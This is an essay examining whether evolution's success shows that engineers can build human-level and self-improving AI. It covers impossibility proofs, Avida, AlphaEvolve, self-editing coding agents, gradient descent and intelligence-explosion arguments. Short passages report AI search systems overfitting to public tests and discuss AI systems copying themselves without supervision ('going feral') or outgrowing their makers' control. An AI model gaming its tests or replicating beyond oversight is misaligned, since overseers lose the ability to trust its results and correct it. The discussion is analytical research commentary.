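Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step where the learning method receives examples from the other problem. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any examples a computer can generate quickly, including those unrelated to people.

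Human behaviour is much more regular than that. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have the structure of natural images. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can quickly produce. Computer scientists already accepted this, because cryptographers design functions that are quick to compute but extremely hard to learn from their outputs.

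Guerzhoy supports the objection with the task of labelling photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The proof would work equally well if "human-like behaviour" were replaced with "the correct label for a photograph", so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above a fixed level, which is easy.

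The error is similar to applying the no-free-lunch theorems to the real world, because both draw a conclusion about one problem from a result about a whole class of problems. A hard class can contain easy problems. For example, no fast method is known for deciding whether an arbitrary set of logical conditions can all be true together, but the problem is easy if each condition involves only two statements.

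Guerzhoy disputes one possible repair to the proof, which is that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms, including encryption. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include what they wrote, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, predicting the encrypted message is impossible, but this is no more interesting than failing to guess a stranger's password. He also doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads.

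A successful proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task. The network that learned to label ImageNet, for example, was of a kind particularly suited to images. Perhaps no such method exists for human behaviour as a whole, but that would need its own proof.

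This reply defeats the proof, but Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour to be learnable. It was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* and do not address his objection. Language models predict human text far better than chance, although van Rooij and colleagues would expect the models' errors to multiply as situations become more complex.

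### Did evolution do the impossible?

Our existence doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, because Ingenia has to learn from examples of human behaviour, and evolution produced humans without any. But van Rooij and colleagues also conclude more broadly that creating human-level minds is intractable. Evolution is a more serious problem for that conclusion, since it seems strange that evolution made a mind if making one is intractable.

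An earlier paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues, 2020), suggests one possible answer. It examines theories of how people make good decisions quickly. One theory is that evolution gave us a toolbox of simple rules of thumb. Each rule is easy to use, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good toolbox is itself an intractable problem. They found the same for two rival theories. In their view, psychologists who appeal to evolution have moved the difficulty elsewhere without removing it.

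This is a fair criticism of those theories, but it doesn't explain how we got here. Evolution only had to find one set of abilities that worked in the environments our ancestors lived in, which may have been much easier than finding a method that could find a good toolbox for any conceivable environment.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses evolution to argue against intractability arguments in general. Most of them assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven claim that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Suppose this assumption makes it intractable to produce beings who use language. A physical process on Earth produced such beings, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and an observation selection effect may hide how unlikely it was. Guerzhoy thinks it is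 more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck.

His own earlier reply suggests that producing language users might be intractable in general but manageable in the case evolution faced. Intractability also describes how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, not how much work a problem of a given size takes. A search that doubles with every extra bit takes about 10³⁹ steps at 130 bits, fewer than the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's estimate for evolution. Evolution's success therefore doesn't force us to accept either that it was extraordinarily lucky or that a central belief of computer science is wrong.

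### What kind of problem a mind is

The value of foresight varies widely between these models. An ideal designer needs 100 mutations where Chaitin's random evolution needs at least 10,000. For parity, a designer needs 30 examples, while evolution has to search through a billion wirings. Averaged over all possible problems, foresight gives no advantage. Its value depends largely on whether partial success earns a better score, as it does when you weigh something but not when you try to open a combination lock.

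Evolution's record is some evidence about which of these a mind resembles. If human intelligence had been like a long combination lock, selection would almost certainly have failed to find it. Its success suggests a series of partial successes, each good enough for selection to keep, and engineers may be able to find such a series too. This inference is only as strong as the case that evolution was not extremely lucky, and none of the theorems supports that case.

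The theorems show that a designer can be far faster than blind search when the designer has the right knowledge or can learn from individual examples. None of them contains a mathematical description of a mind, so they don't establish how large that advantage is for real minds, and they don't prove that a mind is easy or impossible for engineers to find.

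## What have artificial evolution and modern AI training shown?

Researchers have been running evolution on computers for decades, so there is evidence from experiments as well as theorems about what evolution can do. The early experiments used blind variation, as nature does. In recent ones, a language model chooses what to change. The most capable AI systems are trained differently, without a competing population, and people disagree about what in that training corresponds to evolution.

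### Avida and the ladder of rewards

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a computer world whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves. Each program is a list of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that made it copy itself and 35 that did nothing. Random copying errors replaced, deleted or inserted instructions. Each new program overwrote its parent or a neighbour, which kept the population at 3,600.

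An organism needs energy to run its instructions, and it gets more by performing logic operations on strings of 32 binary digits. Organisms with more energy copy themselves sooner. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, and EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus the instructions that move data between them. The simplest operations doubled an organism's energy supply, and the multiplier doubled with each extra NAND an operation needed, reaching 32 for EQU.

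They then changed which operations earned a reward:

| What earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations that could earn energy only from EQU never evolved it, even though they tested about 21 million candidates each, compared with 12 million in the populations also rewarded for simpler operations. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. Rewarding simpler operations let selection keep partial successes and build on them, whereas a program rewarded only for EQU earned nothing for completing most of the steps. No particular simpler operation was essential, since EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded.

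Fitness did not rise at every step. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line through all 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. One step earlier, a mutation had destroyed the ability to perform the NAND operation and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Selection without foresight can therefore get past a drop in fitness if the drop is brief enough, as this one was.

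Some readers might suspect that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate stages. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages to be useful. That is a good defence of the biology, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to evolve a mind, because nobody knows what series of rewards would lead to one. Designing a program for EQU was also much easier than evolving one. The researchers wrote one by hand in 19 instructions, though it couldn't copy itself.

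### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had already applied blind selection to a physical device, in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He evolved a circuit in a 100-cell corner of a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 binary digits determined how the cells worked and connected. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone.

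Thompson began with 50 random strings. He loaded each into the real chip, measured how well its output separated the two tones, and bred the next 50 strings from the best. After a few thousand generations, he had a circuit that told the tones apart almost perfectly. It had no clock, which an engineer would normally include to time the signals.

Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects that engineers usually ignore or suppress. It also performed less well on another part of the same chip, or at temperatures well outside the range in the experiment. Thompson had tested his candidates in one place and over a narrow range of temperatures, so selection did not favour designs that would work under other conditions.

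We worried that designers might never find a design in which everything affects everything else. Thompson got a small example of such a design without understanding it, but he still had to know what he wanted and how to measure it.

### Evolving a way to learn

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an attempt to evolve machine learning algorithms. The researchers started from empty programs, modified them at random, and periodically selected those that did best on small learning tasks. In one experiment, this process produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method used to train today's leading AI models.

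When the researchers started from a working algorithm instead, evolution adapted it to the task. Programs that needed to avoid memorising their examples evolved operations similar to dropout, a technique engineers use to switch off parts of a network at random during training. Programs that needed to learn faster evolved steps that shrank as training went on, which is another standard technique.

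Engineers already knew all of these methods, so the result is more impressive as a test of evolution than as a contribution to AI. It shows that blind selection can find good ideas about learning in an enormous space of mostly useless programs. But the researchers had chosen the mathematical operations and the tasks, and the resulting learning programs were small. Nobody has evolved anything close to a human-level mind this way.

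### AlphaEvolve

Most random changes to a program do nothing useful, and many break it. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that combines such a model with an evolutionary search:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any candidate.
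2. The system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, plus a few others for inspiration.
3. It assembles these programs and their scores into a prompt. The person can add equations, instructions or research papers.
4. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
5. The system makes the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
6. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

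In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had found one that needs fewer and can also be extended to larger matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent.

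Google uses some of AlphaEvolve's results. One new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Another change shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has since become a regular tool for designing AI chips. It also helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of cases in a power-grid problem, up from 14 per cent. The method doesn't depend on Google's models, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

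Both the evolution and the language model contribute to AlphaEvolve's results. The results got worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes, and also when they used only a small model. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system with small models, needed millions of proposals for a problem, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information about earlier attempts, so better models may not account for the whole difference.

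### Mutation without blindness

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that mimics natural selection, in which the model "mutates" the better programs. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the model picks changes that are likely to improve the score, whereas natural mutations arise regardless of whether they help. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model proposes enlarging a neural network so that it can learn more complex features, and adds a safeguard against memorising the training examples. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) more aptly calls language models in such systems "intelligent mutation operators".

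The model can't fully predict which changes will work. The program behind the matrix result emerged over 15 mutations, and the system had to test every proposal. In Simonton's terms, prior knowledge of an idea's usefulness is somewhere between zero and one. Because it is above zero, AlphaEvolve is a poor test of what blind selection can do. It is better evidence for Campbell's view that people make discoveries by trial and error, provided we drop his claim that the trials are blind.

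### A coding agent that edits itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes to the code instead of requiring a proof.

Their system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus some ordinary code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it evolves:

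1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
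5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

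Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the process mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, so letting improved agents make the changes helped. Results were also worse when the researchers dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent, because one bad change made later progress harder. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance, much as the line that led to EQU included a harmful mutation.

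The improvements also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. But the researchers had deliberately made the original agent very simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. The best evolved agent was about as good as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, and worse than the best commercial agents.

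Others have since extended the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates each agent by how productive all its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. In the original system, each agent looked for improvements by following a fixed procedure written by people. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too.

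Hyperagents did about as well as the original system at coding, and much better at other tasks. Their score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent, while an agent designed by people scored 63 per cent. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed mainly by giving answers in the wrong format. The language model, the tests and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

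### What the searches change

A search can raise its score without finding a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.

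About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had already deleted. Natural selection is wasteful in a similar way, since lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer who kept notes would repeat discarded work less often, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what it has already discarded.

They also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method and 24 trials each. Of the 15 tuned programs they could compare with their run's final score, 13 matched or beat it. Much of the later evolution therefore achieved no more than ordinary tuning could.

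When the researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, the models almost never wrote the same program, but they typically recovered about three-quarters of the score with a different one. This suggests that many breakthroughs depended less on a lucky edit than on what the model could already do when given the right earlier programs. Each run lasted only 100 steps, so longer searches might behave differently.

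### Selection by people

A person decides what counts as success in AlphaEvolve, and this can be much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system spent many months discovering hidden constraints and refining the rewards that led to valid solutions. Pelleriti and colleagues found that systems can overfit to an imperfect test, making gains on it that do not carry over to another test. On programming problems with a public test and a hidden one, two of the four systems overfitted to the public test on at least 30 per cent of the problems.

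In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat AI development as a form of domestication. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to become selfish. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs, because what evolves depends on who or what does the selecting.

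They describe two ways intelligence can guide evolution. It can direct the variation, as a language model does in AlphaEvolve, or the selection, as breeders do. They think guided selection matters more. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems have met that standard so far, because people, rather than competition in the wild, have decided which ones to develop, copy and release, including GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5.

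A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are. Selection by people can also have unintended results. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeders who changed a population by keeping the animals they liked best. Developers may do something similar when a test rewards a trait they never meant to encourage. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they could "go feral", in Boudry and Friederich's phrase, and blind selection might take over. Even then, sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own evolution.

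If this account is right, AI's success so far is evidence about what people can achieve by guiding a search, but only weak evidence about what would happen if they set up a world and left it alone, as a full rerun of evolution would require.

### How gradient descent works

Developers don't produce language models by breeding them. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions or more. Engineers choose the network's structure, the training data and a measure of error. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of text, and the error is large if the model gave a low probability to what actually came next. Training then repeats four steps:

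1. Run the network on a batch of examples and measure the error.
2. Calculate, for every parameter, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the error. These slopes together are the gradient.
3. Move every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Go on to the next batch.

For a single parameter *w*, the rule in its simplest form is:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

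Suppose raising *w* by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is 2, so with a step size of 0.01, training lowers *w* by 0.02.

The calculation is efficient because it gives all the slopes at once, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network. In a blind search, the only way to find a change's effect is to try it. Testing a billion parameters separately would take a billion trials just to find the direction of the next small step.

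Developers usually add later stages of training that look more like selection. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a test scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Dennett's Skinnerian creatures learn roughly this way. But there is still no population of models in which some are discarded and others produce new models.

### Is it design or selection?

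Gradient descent resembles design because it bases each small change on a calculation of what that change will do. But the calculation covers only the next small step, so gradient descent can't plan changes that make a network worse at first in order to improve it later, as an engineer can. It also resembles selection because it produces networks that work in ways nobody specified and that researchers can only partly explain.

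The people who set up the training are designers in the full sense, because they want a capable system and choose data and structures that they foresee will help. They mainly design the process that finds the parameters, which is what Sutton means by meta-design.

People therefore don't need to understand intelligence before they can build it. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and that AI has advanced a lot through gradient descent, also without much understanding.

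This reply is right about the finished product, but engineers did have to understand a lot about learning, including how to calculate the slopes, which network structures train well and how to spread the work over thousands of chips. Natural selection worked without such knowledge, so it needed an enormous number of trials. The history of AI so far also doesn't guarantee that engineers can produce every remaining ability without a better theory of intelligence.

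### What in AI corresponds to evolution?

An AI training run resembles evolution in that both are long processes that turn something simple into something intelligent, but it can also correspond to what one animal learns in its lifetime.

| In nature | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The training run | Research by engineers |
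| The genome | The trained parameters | The code for the network and its training |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the model picks up while in use | The training run |

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued against the evolutionary version in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what we have been calling human-level AI.) In evolution, an outer process of selection built an inner algorithm, the brain, which learns and thinks. Byrnes expected that people would write the learning algorithm themselves and leave smaller jobs, such as choosing settings, to automated search. Searching over learning algorithms takes a lot of computation because each candidate must learn for a long time before anyone can tell how good it is. People also already know a lot about how to write such algorithms.

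This has turned out to be partly right. Engineers wrote the training methods behind today's models and didn't have to rerun evolution to find them. But much of what a language model does when it reasons through a problem arose during training and isn't in anything the engineers wrote. That is closer to the evolutionary picture than to the one Byrnes prefers.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, emphasised a different contrast between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow beyond its makers' control, and some people cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent. Pope replies that selection changes the genome only once per generation, while a brain learns continually. For most of history, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Human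 abilities then rose quickly because culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training has no comparable barrier to remove, because what a model learns is stored directly in parameters that people can keep and copy.

If Pope is right, we should compare a training run with a childhood, and evolution with the decades of research before that run. This comparison favours engineers, because researchers found workable learning methods after far fewer trials than evolution needed. Training runs also already use more computation than Cotra estimates for one human life, though far less than she estimates for evolution.

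Neither comparison fits completely. A child learns to talk from at most a few hundred million words, while developers train their largest models on trillions. One likely reason is that evolution has prepared the child's brain to learn language, or at least to learn efficiently, whereas a network starts from random parameters. Training would then replace part of evolution as well as a child's learning, so we can't work out how much computation a mind should need by choosing one column of the table.

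### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI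 Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had already called the summer of 2025 a turning point in what AI could do.

AI systems have also contributed outside mathematics. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, which allowed complex molecular simulations to run on Google's Willow quantum processor. AlphaEvolve had also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent.

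Today's language models still have weaknesses. Epoch AI tested six recent ones on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

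On this evidence, the models don't yet count as human-level AI.

### How much the analogy still has to do

Where machines already have an ability, we no longer need evolution as evidence that engineers can produce it. Moravec had little other evidence in the 1970s, but people have since built machines that hold conversations, write programs and prove difficult theorems.

This evidence also bears directly on engineers' skill, which the evolutionary argument could never establish. Developers built these systems without repeating evolution's search, so they must have found a way to avoid most of it. That answers the worry about how much search is needed, at least for the abilities that machines have now.

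The analogy is still useful for abilities that machines lack. Evolution produced brains that can judge the quality of their own research and learn a new job from a few weeks' experience. Both abilities are therefore physically possible, and the weaknesses of today's models don't indicate a physical limit. But evolution's success doesn't show whether gradient descent on language models will produce these abilities or engineers will need another method. The recent rate of progress is better evidence about that, though it is far from conclusive.

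### Learning from people who had already evolved

Human writing complicates the comparison between evolution and AI training, because evolution began without anything like it. Text contains facts, arguments, plans and corrections that people worked out over thousands of years. A model trained on it starts with the results of a great deal of trial and error by evolved minds.

Training on existing text hardly matters to the question of whether people can make artificial minds, because engineers are entitled to use that text, just as the Wright brothers were entitled to use bicycle chains. It matters more when someone uses AI's success to confirm that intelligence is easy to find from scratch.

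Machines don't always need human examples. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any person at the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. People had still designed its learning algorithm. Go also has a built-in test, since every game ends with a winner, so a system can improve on human play by learning from the results of its own games.

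Lean provides a similar test for mathematics, because the computer accepts or rejects each proof. AlphaEvolve also needs such a test, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring experiments by hand are beyond its scope. Epoch AI, by contrast, had to grade the models' work by hand. Researchers have to decide which findings matter, and the models struggled to do this. A model can learn a lot about such judgements from human text, but it is less clear how it could learn to make better ones than people do. This difficulty did not arise in natural selection, because organisms that failed its test left no offspring.

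## Does the argument reach minds that improve themselves?

Natural selection has produced many kinds of brain, but as far as we know, no animal redesigns its own brain and passes the new design on to its young. People have recently learned to edit genes, but nobody has used this to make a more intelligent person. So someone could accept that evolution's success shows people can build minds, and still doubt that those minds will improve themselves.

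The lack of natural examples is only weak evidence that self-improvement is hard, because no animal can do what redesigning its own brain sensibly would require. It would have to read its own wiring, try a change on a copy, and go back to the old version if the change did harm. A program with access to its own files could in principle do all of this.

### The nearest natural cases

In a footnote to his 2010 paper, Chalmers considers whether evolution is a case of lesser minds making greater ones, since our ancestors were less intelligent than we are. He allows that it "might count as an indirect example", but he means something more direct by creating a mind.

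A recursive self-improver gets better at improving itself as it becomes more intelligent, whereas an ape that was slightly cleverer than its parents was no better at designing clever children. Intelligence may have sped up selection indirectly, for example if clever rivals made life harder for everyone else, but the mutations were still undirected. Our ancestry therefore shows that a long series of improvements is possible, but not what happens when each improvement helps to make the next.

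Human culture does have this kind of feedback, because inventions such as writing make later inventions easier. Robin Hanson, who commented on Chalmers's paper, thought culture would eventually produce superintelligence even without an explosion in AI. He also pointed to the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers objects that Hanson ignores how long this would take. At three points per decade, scores would rise by 90 points in three centuries. That might take people past today's most intelligent humans, but not nearly as far past them as humans are past mice. Hanson had suggested that communities gained that much intelligence over the last 100,000 years, but Chalmers sees no reason to expect culture to produce another gain that large within a few centuries.

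Culture is also hard to use as a precedent because the number of people grew along with their knowledge. We can't easily tell how much of the acceleration came from better tools and how much from more inventors.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for self-improving machines that most later writers start from. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed this machine, it could design a better machine than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built by 2000.

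Good's reasoning implies that each machine will be better than the last, but not by how much. If the first machine could make a successor only 1 per cent better than itself, that successor could make one only 0.01 per cent better, and the gains kept shrinking at that rate, no machine would ever be much more than 1 per cent better than the first.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The evolutionary argument supports only the claim that there will be AI. Chalmers adds two premises, that AI will lead to AI+ (the extension premise) and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (the amplification premise). He expects each step to take decades at most, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it.

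### Which methods can people extend?

Chalmers defends the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. If people make AI by such a method, they will soon be able to improve the method, and the improved method will produce AI+.

Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. As Chalmers points out, parents don't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. They start a process that evolved, and they have no simple way to adjust it for more intelligence. Genetic engineering might change that, but engineers would have to work out what to adjust.

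Machine learning is more promising. Engineers can improve the learning algorithm, supply more or better data, or train for longer. They can extend artificial evolution in similar ways, with a better test of fitness or a longer run. Such changes have already improved the leading AI models many times. But past gains don't guarantee that machine learning will produce models that exceed human ability at everything, especially where models learn mainly from human examples and nobody has a reliable test for better work.

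Chalmers rests his main case for AI on brain emulation, but emulation is less promising as a route to AI+. Making an accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, so emulation alone doesn't lead to AI+. It could still help indirectly, because people could run the emulated brain faster, experiment on it or put many copies to work on AI. Someone who rejects the evolutionary argument in favour of emulation therefore needs another method to get past the human level.

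A critic could reply that human intelligence is a local optimum, or that people can make minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers admits that both are possible but finds neither very plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if the most intelligent minds people could build were exactly as intelligent as people.

### The proportionality thesis

People could use an extendible method to improve AI past the human level, but the amplification premise depends on what the machines can do. Chalmers supports this premise with the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, it should be able to make a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

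The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains stay the same size. The table sets the first designer's ability at 1. In the first column, ability after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ. In the last column, the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 95% as large as the last | Each gain is half as large as the last |
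|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 6.0 | 1.21 |
| No end | No limit | 7.0 | 1.21 |

Constant gains multiply ability more than a hundredfold in 50 generations, while gains that halve each time level off about 21 per cent above the start. In the middle column, ability is still close to the first column after ten generations, but it never gets much further than seven times the starting level. We therefore can't tell from a few early successes whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Progress in any of the columns would also stop at a single step that no machine in the series could take, like a gap in Kelly's uneven ladder.

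The table counts generations, not years, and later generations may take less time if the machines design faster computers for themselves. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. Physical limits would eventually stop this series, but the machines could improve a great deal before then.

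The meaning of "10 per cent more intelligent" is unclear. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. If an ability goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, it grows tenfold each time, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3, which looks like diminishing returns because the percentage increase is smaller each time. Growth on a scale matters only if the scale measures something people care about.

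Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the concept of general intelligence. This version requires some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system make other systems with more of it. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as skill at science. Otherwise we might get programs that keep getting better at writing programs but are not much use for anything else. In principle, this process could begin with a system that is well below human level in most ways but good at improving itself.

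Chalmers gives little evidence for proportionality. He argues that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. He also thinks a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger.

Chalmers's reply includes a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher could teach better than any existing teacher, including at teaching people to teach. Its pupils would be even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not make pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and partly because human brains can absorb only so much. Machines might escape the limits of the brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't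 make Good's argument convincing.

### McDermott's objection

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. The last column of the table shows this. Chalmers replied that his argument already rules out such a series, because it defines each new generation as better than its maker by at least a fixed amount.

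The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that machines will be able to keep making gains of that size. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to show that. He acknowledges this, and says he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the thesis.

McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers agrees, but he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which may take just a small improvement. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. A designer has an advantage over blind selection here, because it need not stop at the top of one hill on the fitness landscape. It might see a better area some distance away and leap to it, though nobody knows how far ahead a superhuman designer could see.

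Even if human thinking is already close to the best possible algorithm, machines could still be faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagines a being that could do as much in one second as the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. Its effects on the world would be much the same whether or not we called it more intelligent than us.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

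David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He is willing to grant that machines may reach the human level, and he doesn't deny that they could improve themselves somewhat.

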